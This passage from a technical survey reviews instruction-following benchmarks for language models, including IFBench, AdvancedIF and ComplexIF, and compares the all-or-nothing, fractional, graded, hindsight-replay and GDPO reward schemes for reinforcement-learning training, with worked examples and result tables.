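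*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) extended the yes/no approach to a wider range of requests. It has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. About half of the instructions come from an earlier dataset and average 2.7 questions each. Experts wrote the rest, which average 6.3. For every instruction, one expert wrote the questions and a second had to agree that they were clear and atomic. Human annotators agreed with each other more often when answering these questions than when rating whole responses from 1 to 5. The researchers then used GPT-4 as the judge because it was cheap and accurate, though less accurate than human experts.

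InFoBench's score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions in the whole benchmark. An instruction with ten questions therefore counts five times as much as one with two. The harder half of the benchmark accounts for 69% of the score.

### Unfamiliar constraints and larger numbers of them

By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had overfitted their models to IFEval's 25 constraint types. They built IFBench from 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Each of its 300 prompts adds one or two of these constraints to a real user request from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Annotators checked that the constraints suited each request, and programs verify whether responses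 satisfy them.

Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Zhang, Yin and colleagues later measured the open model Qwen3-32B at 89.0% on IFEval and 31.9% on IFBench, both under loose scoring. Overfitting may contribute to such a gap, but so may the difficulty of IFBench's constraints, which the researchers chose to be challenging. Training on varied constraints helped. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on IFEval's constraint types and 29 others, none of them in IFBench, and its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%.

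*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) varies both the number of constraints in a prompt and how they are presented. Its 1,200 test prompts start from conversations that users shared online. GPT-4o added the constraints, people reviewed the results, and each prompt has its own checking program. A third of the prompts demonstrate the constraints through examples, a third list them, and a third work them into the prose. GPT-4o scored 70.5% with examples, 62.5% with lists and 59.0% with prose. Most other models also did best with examples.

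MulDimIF has four levels. Level I has one or two constraints of a single type, and Level IV has four to eight constraints of four types. Average accuracy across 18 models fell from 80.8% at Level I to 36.8% at Level IV. If Level IV consisted of four independent groups of constraints, each as difficult as Level I, multiplying their success rates would give 43%, which accounts for most of the fall.

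*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* introduced IFScale in 2025. Every task in the benchmark is to write a business report that includes a set of specified keywords, up to 500 of them. With 500 keywords, the best of 20 models had a per-constraint accuracy of 68%. A model that included each keyword independently with probability 0.99 would include all 500 in only 0.7% of its reports.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) explains that the strongest models in the study showed "threshold decay", in which accuracy held steady as the list of instructions grew and then declined more sharply beyond a certain point. Distyl AI, the company behind IFScale, also reports a bias towards earlier instructions. These results show how well a model tracks many simple requirements. They are less informative about competition between constraints, since including one keyword rarely prevents a model from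 including another.

### AdvancedIF

AdvancedIF, whose expert-written rubrics appeared in the previous section, has 1,645 dialogues. Some test standing instructions in a system prompt, a text that a developer places before the conversation. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks each criterion, and a response passes only if it meets them all. He and colleagues published these scores in 2025:

| Category | Dialogues | Average criteria | Average turns | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
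|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single request | 402 | 7.4 | 1 | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| Average of the categories | | | | 77.9% | 74.7% |

GPT-5's 86.9% on single requests corresponds to about 98% accuracy per criterion if the criteria are independent. Both models did worse when instructions carried over from earlier turns, even though those dialogues had fewer criteria.

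The experts kept a prompt only if a model they were given failed on it. This makes the benchmark hard, so its scores understate how often models succeed on ordinary requests.

### ComplexIF

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that combines several constraints with longer conversations. One part has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints checked by a program. The other has 1,471 tasks, each with up to 20 criteria, mostly checked by a judge. In both parts, the model writes only the last response of a prepared conversation, and that response must meet every constraint still in force.

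#### Making sure that each task has a solution

Random combinations of constraints can be impossible to satisfy. For the program-checked part, the researchers guard against this in five steps:

1. A language model takes a request from an older benchmark, such as InFoBench, and removes all its formatting requirements, leaving only a topic.
2. The pipeline draws one to three constraints from IFBench. Six constraint types that would take up the whole response, such as answering only with one of four options, never appear together with others.
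3. A model playing the user plans a conversation of four to ten turns. It asks only about content, so it can't add a formatting request that contradicts a constraint.
4. Another prompt works the constraints into the user's messages. A program discards the task if the rewriting changed or dropped a number or a quoted phrase.
5. A strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, plays the assistant and writes up to eight final responses. The task stays in the benchmark only if at least one of them meets every constraint.

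The last step is decisive because a single successful response proves that the constraints are compatible. It still lets very difficult tasks through. If the strong model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, the task has a 57% chance of surviving (1 − 0.9⁸). In an analysis of 1,168 tasks, all 14 tested models failed the same 421 (36%).

For the judged part, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new conversations and rubrics modelled on AdvancedIF, as well as the solutions. The proof is weaker for this part because it relies on a judge's verdicts for most criteria. The selection may also favour Claude Opus 4.6, since it solved every task in this part at least once. It had the highest score on this part, 76.5%.

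#### More constraints

The best model on the program-checked part, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average over 14 models was 25.1%. Pass rates fell quickly as constraints accumulated:

| | 1 constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, pass rate | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, pass rate | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, pass rate | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
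| Average of 14 models, pass rate | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Average of 14 models, per-constraint accuracy | 33.4% | 40.1% | 37.6% |

With three constraints, most models passed about a third as often as with one, and the two Gemini models passed about half as often. In the judged part, the average pass rate fell from 75.7% on tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% on tasks with 15 to 20.

Many failures are near misses. In one task, the last word of each sentence had to become the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence of its poem with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the program rejected the whole response.

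Per-constraint accuracy didn't fall, so Xu and colleagues conclude that additional constraints don't make each one harder to satisfy, and that the difficulty comes from having to satisfy all of them at once. But the solvability filter could hide a real loss of per-constraint accuracy. A very difficult constraint is more likely to survive the filter alone than alongside two others, so the tasks with three constraints may contain easier ones. In FollowBench, which adds constraints to the same request, GPT-4's per-constraint accuracy did fall, from 84.7% to 72.3%.

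Failures on different constraints also tend to occur together. Every model's pass rate was higher than it would be if failures were independent, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to tasks in which every constraint is hard to satisfy, where the failures concentrate.

#### Longer conversations

Increasing conversation length from four to ten user turns made no detectable difference. The estimated change was +0.5 percentage points per extra turn, with a standard error of about the same size. Models met constraints from the first turn as often as those given just before the final response.

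This result may differ from AdvancedIF's, where scores were lower for conversations than for single requests, because AdvancedIF's conversations include scattered details and repeated edits. A model has to work out which instructions still apply, whereas in ComplexIF each constraint stays in force. ComplexIF's ten-turn conversations are also fairly short. Xu and colleagues point to SEQUOR, a benchmark with 50-turn conversations, on which accuracy does decline.

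#### More reasoning

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In ComplexIF, turning reasoning on raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and that of Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B improved from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. With reasoning on, the Qwen models' responses grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

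For the main ranking, Xu and colleagues ran the commercial models with reasoning on and nearly all the open models with it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scores 37.6%, higher than Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.5% and second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the gap between commercial and open models may therefore come from this difference in settings.

Reasoning doesn't always help. In MulDimIF, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason scored 32.7%, while the ordinary version scored 36.2%. An earlier version of AdvancedIF reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same with minimal thinking (74.5%) as with full thinking (74.7%), but the July 2026 version puts the score with minimal thinking at 69.4%.

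#### Different judges

Xu and colleagues had three models judge the same responses in the judged part of the benchmark. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6's own responses scored 82.0% when it judged them and 73.3% when GPT-5.5 did. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, differed by only 1.8 points, averaged across the three judges.

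Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of the criteria, but a pass rate magnifies small differences. Tasks in this part have 6.8 criteria on average, so if one judge says "no" to one more criterion in every hundred, up to seven more tasks in every hundred can fail.

The three judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, and all put Claude Opus 4.6 first. Rankings from one judge are therefore fairly reliable, but a pass rate means little unless we know which judge produced it. This also applies to AdvancedIF, which uses a single judge.

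### Which benchmarks are saturated

IFEval is saturated, meaning that frontier models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to reach 94.0% on it under loose scoring.

Leading models are getting closer to the maximum score on IFBench. Ai2, which created the benchmark, reported 2026 results from the testing company Artificial Analysis in which Grok 4.20 scored 82.9% and Grok 4.3 scored 81.3%. A year earlier, most leading models had scored below 50%.

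Progress on IFScale has also been fast. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a 2026 rerun of the test in which newer models handled about ten times as many rules as the models in the original study did. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, so this is a vendor's measurement.

AdvancedIF and ComplexIF still leave room for improvement in their published results:

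| Benchmark | Constraints or criteria per prompt | Verifier | Highest published pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | up to 20 | judge | 77.9% (GPT-5) |
| ComplexIF, program-checked part | 1 to 3 | program | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| ComplexIF, judged part | 1 to 20 | mostly a judge | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The AdvancedIF figure dates from 2025, and the July 2026 version of the paper still lists GPT-5 as the best model. The ComplexIF scores are newer but also predate the latest frontier models, which may do considerably better. ComplexConstraints, from the previous section, isn't saturated either.

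### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these benchmarks exclude incompatible constraints. Zhou and colleagues filtered out illogical prompts, Ye and colleagues discarded instructions with conflicts, and Xu and colleagues required a working solution. This makes the scores easier to interpret, since a perfect response is always possible. But real users contradict themselves, and a high score doesn't show whether a model would notice the contradiction, ask about it or silently ignore one of the constraints. ConInstruct and similar benchmarks test this separately.

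The benchmarks also rarely control how much compatible constraints compete with each other. A prompt that asks for a title, a keyword and no commas counts as equally complex as one that asks for full coverage of a topic, a warm tone and a tight word limit, because both have three constraints.

Nearly all of these benchmarks give every constraint the same importance. If a message announcing a price rise must give three reasons and avoid the word "sorry", a version that says "sorry" and a version that gives no reasons each miss one constraint. They get the same fractional score, and both fail an all-or-nothing test, though most customers would probably mind the missing reasons more. *TOWER* (2024) tried to correct this for InFoBench by arranging each instruction's requirements in a tree and giving them different weights.

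A response can also pass a program's check of its form and still be poor. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice, a rule a model can obey while producing a useless recipe. When they trained a model on program-checked constraints, its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of overall response quality, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

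Finally, many of the prompts are unlike the long instructions that companies write for AI agents. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected such instructions and found that they average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. *LIFT* (2026) also points out that most benchmarks have no constraints that apply to only part of a response.

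## All-or-nothing, fractional and graded rewards

Rules for combining criteria differ in how they score partial success. If a response meets three of four constraints, an all-or-nothing reward gives it 0 and a fractional reward gives it 0.75, whichever constraint it misses. A graded reward also gives partial credit for the missed constraint, with more credit for a nearer miss.

In the first section, the all-or-nothing reward produced no update for the four price-rise messages, while the fractional reward scored A and B equally, and above C and D. The rewards still differ once the policy finds a message that meets every constraint. Suppose the 68-word message from that section, here called E, replaces C in the group. The table shows each reward with its GRPO advantage in brackets. The mixed reward is the average of the other two.

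| Response | Constraints met | All-or-nothing | Fractional | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 (−0.58) | 0.75 (0) | 0.375 (−0.43) |
| B | 3 | 0 (−0.58) | 0.75 (0) | 0.375 (−0.43) |
| D | 2 | 0 (−0.58) | 0.50 (−1.41) | 0.25 (−0.85) |
| E | 4 | 1 (+1.73) | 1.00 (+1.41) | 1.00 (+1.71) |

The all-or-nothing reward lowers the probability of A and B as much as that of D, although A and B came closer to satisfying every constraint. The fractional reward doesn't change the probability of A or B, and the mixed reward lowers it by less than the all-or-nothing reward does. But when no response in a group satisfies every constraint, the mixed reward equals half the fractional reward. GRPO's normalization cancels the factor of a half, so the two rewards then give the same advantages.

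### Sparse and ambiguous rewards

The main drawback of the all-or-nothing reward is that it is sparse (few responses earn anything). If a policy meets each of ten independent constraints 60% of the time, it meets all ten in 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of its responses. A group of eight responses then contains a complete success with probability 1 − (1 − 0.006)⁸, or about 5%, so about 19 groups out of 20 produce no update. With the fractional reward, all eight responses would get the same score only about once in 40,000 groups.

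The problem shrinks quickly with a better policy or a shorter list. If the policy satisfies each constraint 80% of the time, 60% of groups contain a complete success. With a 60% rate per constraint but only four constraints, 67% of groups do.

The FizzBuzz task from the first section is an extreme case, since only 2 of about 5.5 million possible programs are correct. Yamashita and colleagues trained policies on three versions of it, with five runs each and 512,000 sampled programs per run. None of the 15 runs with the all-or-nothing reward reached a 90% chance of producing a correct program, while seven runs with the fractional reward did.

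Developers can also reduce sparsity by changing the training data. *Rufus-Air*, a 2026 recipe that uses the all-or-nothing reward, discards prompts that a teacher model can't complete in four attempts. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints one at a time. For the price-rise message, the policy would first practise the word limit, then the word limit and the three reasons, and so on up to the full list. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model trained without this curriculum scored 1.9 to 4.0 points lower on five benchmarks. The paper's reward already averaged results across constraints, so the curriculum helped even without an all-or-nothing rule.

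The fractional reward is denser but can be ambiguous. A and B both score 0.75, although A leaves out a reason and B is too long, so an update that favours both also reinforces both faults. A higher score can also mislead because the lower-scoring response may be better on some constraints, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on replaying failures. B outscores C, for example, even though B exceeds the word limit and C does not. Methods such as POLPO, GDPO and Rubrics to Tokens address this by training on each constraint's result separately.

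### Which rule trains better models

The strongest evidence for the all-or-nothing reward comes from RIFL, Meta's training method. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model, on roughly 10,000 prompts with generated rubrics. One judge checked the criteria during training, and another, o3-mini, scored the finished model on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge. Using separate judges makes it less likely that the gains came from exploiting the training judge.

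With the all-or-nothing reward, the pass rate on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The MultiChallenge score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, while the IFEval score, already near the maximum, barely changed (89.9% to 90.0%). The strict reward showed no sign of harming general quality. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, rose from 84.8% to 88.8% on the older version and from 30.9% to 31.7% on the newer one.

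He and colleagues then repeated the training with the fractional and mixed rewards. The last column below recalculates each average from the three categories:

| Reward | Complex single request | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Published average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
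| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 | 52.8 |

The row for the mixed reward contains an error, because its three category scores average 52.8, not the published 55.7. Both the November 2025 preprint by He and colleagues and the July 2026 conference version give these figures. Since 55.7 is also the row's first entry, someone may have copied it into the wrong cell. The mixed reward ranks second if the published average is right, but last if the three category scores are right.

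The fractional row is also odd. Training with this reward apparently lowered the score on single requests by 10.9 points and produced the best score on instructions from earlier turns. Every other model in the paper scores higher on single requests than on instructions from earlier turns. The two figures may have been swapped, since switching them would make the row resemble the others without changing its average, but this is only a guess. If the figures are correct, the all-or-nothing reward leads by 4.5 points when every category counts equally and by 2.0 when every dialogue does.

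Yamashita and colleagues provide a more careful comparison, with three training runs for each reward. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on IFM5, the prompts with one to five program-checked constraints from the first section, and separately on MulDimIF. The table shows pass rates, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Test | All-or-nothing | Fractional |
|---|---|---|
| IFM5, one constraint | 90.7 ± 0.4 | 90.1 ± 0.6 |
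| IFM5, three constraints | 45.8 ± 1.1 | 48.7 ± 2.3 |
| IFM5, five constraints | 19.8 ± 2.6 | 20.5 ± 1.1 |
| IFM5, overall | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 57.1 ± 1.7 |
| MulDimIF, Level I | 95.3 ± 0.3 | 95.2 ± 0.7 |
| MulDimIF, Level IV | 83.0 ± 1.5 | 85.6 ± 2.4 |
| MulDimIF, overall | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 89.1 ± 1.0 |

The fractional reward scores slightly higher on both tests, but the overall differences are smaller than the variation between its own runs. Its advantage comes from the harder prompts, where reward sparsity should matter most.

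The gap was much larger on MathIF, a benchmark of mathematics problems that also place constraints on the response. Yamashita and colleagues trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and tested it on 420 problems, with intermediate reasoning ("thinking") turned off and on:

| | Untrained | All-or-nothing | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off: all constraints met | 31.2% | 55.7% | 76.0% |
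| Thinking off: correct answer | 13.8% | 31.4% | 27.1% |
| Thinking off: both | 5.7% | 20.2% | 19.3% |
| Thinking on: all constraints met | 25.2% | 41.9% | 70.5% |
| Thinking on: correct answer | 25.0% | 27.1% | 38.8% |
| Thinking on: both | 6.2% | 22.6% | 30.7% |

With thinking off, the fractional reward produced far better compliance but fewer correct answers. The share of responses that were both compliant and correct was almost the same, a difference of about four problems. With thinking on, the fractional reward did better on every measure.

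Partial credit may not explain that whole result. For the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward, failed responses met about 8% of their constraints on average with thinking on and 42% with thinking off. Responses that run out of space before reaching an answer would produce this pattern.

Two other groups used both rules as baselines for their own methods. Wen and colleagues, who developed ScopeIF, found that the fractional reward scored 2.7 points higher for Qwen3-4B and 3.9 points higher for Qwen3-8B, averaged over four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues compared the rules on three models and seven benchmarks. The fractional reward scored higher in 17 of the 21 comparisons, and its average lead across all 21 was 0.7 points.

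#### Why the results might differ

The starting success rate explains part of the pattern. Before training, the ScopeIF models passed only 5% to 7% of that method's own test instructions, and the MathIF model achieved both goals on about 6% of problems. The fractional reward had a clear lead in most of these comparisons. Initial pass rates were higher on IFM5 (27.1%) and MulDimIF (57.3%), where the gap was under a point. Llama 4 Maverick started at 51.4% on AdvancedIF, so if its training prompts were about as difficult, most groups would have contained both successes and failures. That would explain why the all-or-nothing reward worked for RIFL, but not why it did better.

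He and colleagues suggest two reasons why the all-or-nothing reward did better. The first is that it matches the benchmark, which also requires every criterion to be met. However, Yamashita and colleagues also measured complete success, and the fractional reward did at least as well on IFM5 and MulDimIF. The second reason is that an imperfect judge adds more noise to a fractional reward.

A calculation supports the second reason. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the judge gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently. If one response is perfect and another misses a single criterion, their rewards compare as follows:

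| Reward | Perfect response scores higher | Tie | Flawed response scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Fractional | 70% | 23% | 7% |

The fractional reward ranks the pair correctly more often, but it also gets the order wrong more often. To get a high all-or-nothing reward, the flawed response needs a mistaken "yes" on the criterion it missed and no mistakes on the other nine.

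Noise could therefore favour the all-or-nothing reward in RIFL, where a judge checked every criterion, but not on IFM5, where programs did. Zhang and colleagues' results count against this explanation, because they also used a judge for soft constraints and the fractional reward still did slightly better. Model size could also explain the difference, since Llama 4 Maverick is much larger than the models in the other comparisons, which had at most eight billion parameters. None of these studies varied the judge's error rate while keeping the model and data fixed, so the cause remains open. RIFL's result may also be partly chance, because its main scores come from single runs and its comparison of rewards doesn't report variation between runs.

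### ScopeIF: credit for near misses

The fractional reward gives an 81-word message the same zero for length as a 300-word one. Wen and colleagues designed ScopeIF to distinguish such cases. The judge measures each part of the response that the constraint covers, for example by counting its words, and a formula converts the measurements into a grade.

For each part j, the calculation starts with the relative violation

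vⱼ = dⱼ / sⱼ

where dⱼ is the distance from the permitted range and sⱼ is a typical size for that range, so that words and paragraphs become comparable. The violation is 0 if the measurement is within the range. It then becomes a score between 0 and 1:

rⱼ = exp(−α × vⱼ)

The constant α sets how quickly credit falls, and Wen and colleagues use α = 3. If the constraint covers M parts, its grade g is the geometric mean of their scores:

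g = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_M)^(1/M)

This equals exp(−α × average violation). For the earlier instruction to write ten titles of eight words each, with s = 8, the grade is 0.96 if one title has nine words and 0.69 if all ten do.

Simply averaging the grades would create a new problem. A response that narrowly misses all four of its constraints, with a grade of 0.8 on each, would get 0.8. A response that fully meets three and badly misses the fourth, with a grade of 0.05, would get only 0.76. ScopeIF therefore limits the total partial credit to less than the value of one constraint:

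R = (number of constraints met + average grade of the missed constraints) / number of constraints

The first response now gets 0.20 and the second still gets 0.76. In general, a response that meets m of n constraints gets at least m/n and less than (m + 1)/n, so meeting one more constraint always beats any number of near misses.

#### The price-rise messages under ScopeIF

For the price-rise messages, let s be 80 for the word limit and 3 for the reasons. Suppose B has 110 words and D has 120, A and D each give two reasons, and C gives one. ScopeIF is meant for objective constraints, and a warm tone has no natural unit, so the table measures tone as 1 if the message is warm and 0 if it isn't. With s = 1, a curt message gets a grade of exp(−3) = 0.05.

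| Response | Constraints met | Grades of missed constraints | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | c2: 0.37 | 0.842 | +1.03 |
| B | 3 | c1: 0.32 | 0.831 | +0.95 |
| C | 2 | c2: 0.14, c3: 0.05 | 0.523 | −1.17 |
| D | 2 | c1: 0.22, c2: 0.37 | 0.574 | −0.82 |

A and B no longer tie, but their order depends on the choice of s. With these values, one missing reason lowers the reward as much as about 27 extra words, so B would outrank A if it had 106 words instead of 110. By choosing s, the designer has set how much brevity counts relative to completeness, perhaps without intending to.

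The cap on partial credit also limits only rewards, not advantages. If every response in a group meets the same three constraints and misses the word limit by different amounts, their rewards differ only slightly, but GRPO's normalization still scales these differences up to full-sized advantages. The policy learns to come closer to the word limit, as intended, but any error in measuring the near misses is scaled up by the same factor.

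#### Results

Wen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 16,968 instructions with 1 to 12 constraints each. All the rewards in their comparison used the same data and the same method of checking constraints, so the differences reflect the rewards themselves. The average covers ScopeIF's own test set, IFEval, IFBench and IFHierBench, a benchmark of constraints with nested scopes:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: pass rate on ScopeIF's test | Qwen3-4B: average | Qwen3-8B: pass rate on ScopeIF's test | Qwen3-8B: average |
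|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 5.2% | 40.6 | 7.2% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 10.5% | 47.3 | 14.2% | 49.4 |
| Fractional | 12.8% | 50.0 | 17.7% | 53.3 |
| Graded, plain average | 14.1% | 51.6 | 16.0% | 53.5 |
| Graded, limited partial credit (ScopeIF) | 15.3% | 52.8 | 19.6% | 55.2 |

Without the limit on partial credit, the larger model fully satisfied fewer instructions than it did with the ordinary fractional reward, although its average score was slightly higher. With the limit, both measures improved.

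ScopeIF leads the fractional reward by about two points on each measure. With 1,000 test instructions, a pass rate of 15% has a sampling error of about 1.1 points, so the difference in pass rates is suggestive, though the higher averages for both models support it. The advantage was small for constraints on the whole response and larger for constraints on particular parts, especially nested ones. Scores on three general mathematics, science and knowledge benchmarks changed by at most one point.

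### Hindsight instruction Replay: turning failures into successes

Zhang and colleagues keep the all-or-nothing reward but change the instruction. Their method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), adapts hindsight experience replay, an older reinforcement learning technique. When an attempt misses its goal, the older technique treats the state the attempt reached as the goal. Similarly, when a response fails the full instruction, HiR shortens the instruction to only the constraints the response met, so the response counts as a complete success.

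For each instruction, a training step works as follows:

1. The policy samples six responses, and each gets an all-or-nothing reward.
2. HiR ranks the failed responses by a selection score and picks the best two. If fewer than two failed, the policy generates extra samples.
3. For each selected response, HiR removes the unmet constraints from the instruction.
4. The response gets a reward of 1 under the rewritten instruction.
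5. The policy trains on the original samples and the rewritten ones together.

The selection score for a response y is

F(y) = diversity(y) + λ × (share of constraints met)

Diversity measures how uncertain the policy was while writing the response, using the entropy of its probability distribution at each token. These entropies are summed over the response, so diversity tends to favour longer responses. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step, reaching about 23 after 50 steps and 263 after 100. HiR therefore picks mainly high-diversity responses early in training and later prefers those that came closest to satisfying the full instruction.

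Suppose HiR selects A and B from the four price-rise messages. A then counts as a success for the instruction "write a warm message of at most 80 words without the word 'sorry'", and B counts as a success for "write a warm message that gives all three reasons, without the word 'sorry'". The fractional reward gave A and B the same score, whereas HiR uses each as an example of how to satisfy a different set of constraints.

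A and B also keep their reward of 0 under the original instruction. HiR uses a version of REINFORCE++, which normalizes rewards across the whole training batch instead of within a response group. If the batch held only the four original samples and the two rewritten ones, the advantages would be −0.71 for each original sample and +1.41 for each rewritten one. Training would make A less likely when the instruction asks for all three reasons and more likely when it doesn't. This contrast gives the policy information about which constraint A missed, even though every reward is 0 or 1.

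The policy wrote each replayed response for a different instruction from the one it now trains on. The update corrects for this by comparing the response's current probability under the rewritten instruction with its earlier probability under the original. It also limits the effect of tokens whose two probabilities differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues found that this limit applied to more tokens than in ordinary training, but the policy learned faster from the same number of prompts.

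They trained three models on 16,000 instructions, most with more than five constraints, and tested them on seven benchmarks, including IFEval, IFBench and ComplexBench. These are the average pass rates:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 50.7% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Fractional | 51.4% | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| HiR with randomly chosen responses | 53.2% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
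| HiR | 55.0% | 61.9% | 69.0% |

HiR did better than the fractional reward in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 2.4 to 3.6 points depending on the model. Replaying randomly chosen responses provided half or more of that gain, so replay itself matters at least as much as the selection score. Across three general benchmarks, the largest changes were on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, where Llama gained 2.8 points and Qwen3 4B lost 2.4.

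More than half of Llama's average gain over the untrained model comes from one benchmark, MulDimIF, where its score rose from 35.8% to 84.9%. The training data included material from MulDimIF, so the average overstates the improvement. The comparison with the fractional reward is fairer because both rewards were used with the same training data.

Wen and colleagues later tested HiR with its original training data on Qwen3-4B. It averaged 45.3 on their four benchmarks, below the 50.0 achieved by training with the plain fractional reward on ScopeIF's data. The training instructions also differed, and ScopeIF's were closer to two of the four benchmarks, so we can't tell from these scores which reward is better.

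HiR also can't replace successful exploration. Replaying A teaches the policy to write short messages, and replaying B teaches it to include every reason, but neither is an example of a message that does both. The policy has to combine the two skills itself before it can earn any reward on the original instruction.

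## Training on each constraint's result separately

The fractional reward gives A and B the same 0.75, although they miss different constraints. Several newer methods keep the constraints' results separate for longer before combining them, and some never add them up.

### GDPO: normalizing each constraint first

GRPO adds up the results and then normalizes the total within the response group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reverse these two steps. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds:

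Aᵢ = Σₖ (cᵢₖ − mean(cₖ)) / std(cₖ)

Here cᵢₖ is the result of response i on constraint k, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. A final step normalizes these sums across the whole training batch, so that updates don't grow as the number of constraints grows. For the four price-rise messages, the values before that final step are:

| Response | c1: at most 80 words | c2: all three reasons | c3: warm tone | c4: no "sorry" | Sum |
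|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 | 0 | +1.00 |
| B | −1.00 | +1.73 | +0.58 | 0 | +1.31 |
| C | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.31 |
| D | −1.00 | −0.58 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

B now beats A, because only one message in four gives all the reasons, while two keep to the word limit.

Nobody chose to make the reasons more important. The extra weight comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which for a yes/no constraint met by a share p of the group is √(p(1 − p)). The gap between meeting the constraint and missing it is therefore 1/√(p(1 − p)). In a group of eight:

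| Responses that meet the constraint | Value of meeting it | Value of missing it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 |

The gap is widest when almost all responses in the group fail a constraint or almost all satisfy it. GDPO therefore gives extra weight to both rare successes and rare failures, unlike methods that explicitly give difficult constraints more weight. Message C comes last in the table above because it is the only one with a curt tone.

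GDPO's advantages also reflect how many more constraints one response satisfies than another, which GRPO's normalization removes. With two responses and two constraints, GDPO gives advantages of ±1 if the better response satisfies one more constraint than the other, and ±2 if it satisfies two more.

Normalizing each constraint's result separately can't resolve a pure trade-off, however. Suppose a group contains two messages like A and one like B. Their results are (1, 1, 0) on the word limit and (0, 0, 1) on the reasons, which normalize to (+0.71, +0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, +1.41). Each message's two values sum to zero. Liu and colleagues cite this pattern as a case where GDPO gives nonzero advantages, but the advantages are nonzero only before they are added together.

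#### Results with two or three rewards

The GDPO paper's first experiment trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for the correct format (0 or 1) and another for the correct call (−3 to 3). Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, against 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Accuracy was 29.3%, and the model never learned the format. None of the paper's experiments used instructions with long lists of constraints.

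The second experiment set accuracy on mathematics problems against a limit of 4,000 tokens. These are the results on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Model | Untrained: correct / over the limit | GRPO: correct / over the limit | GDPO: correct / over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
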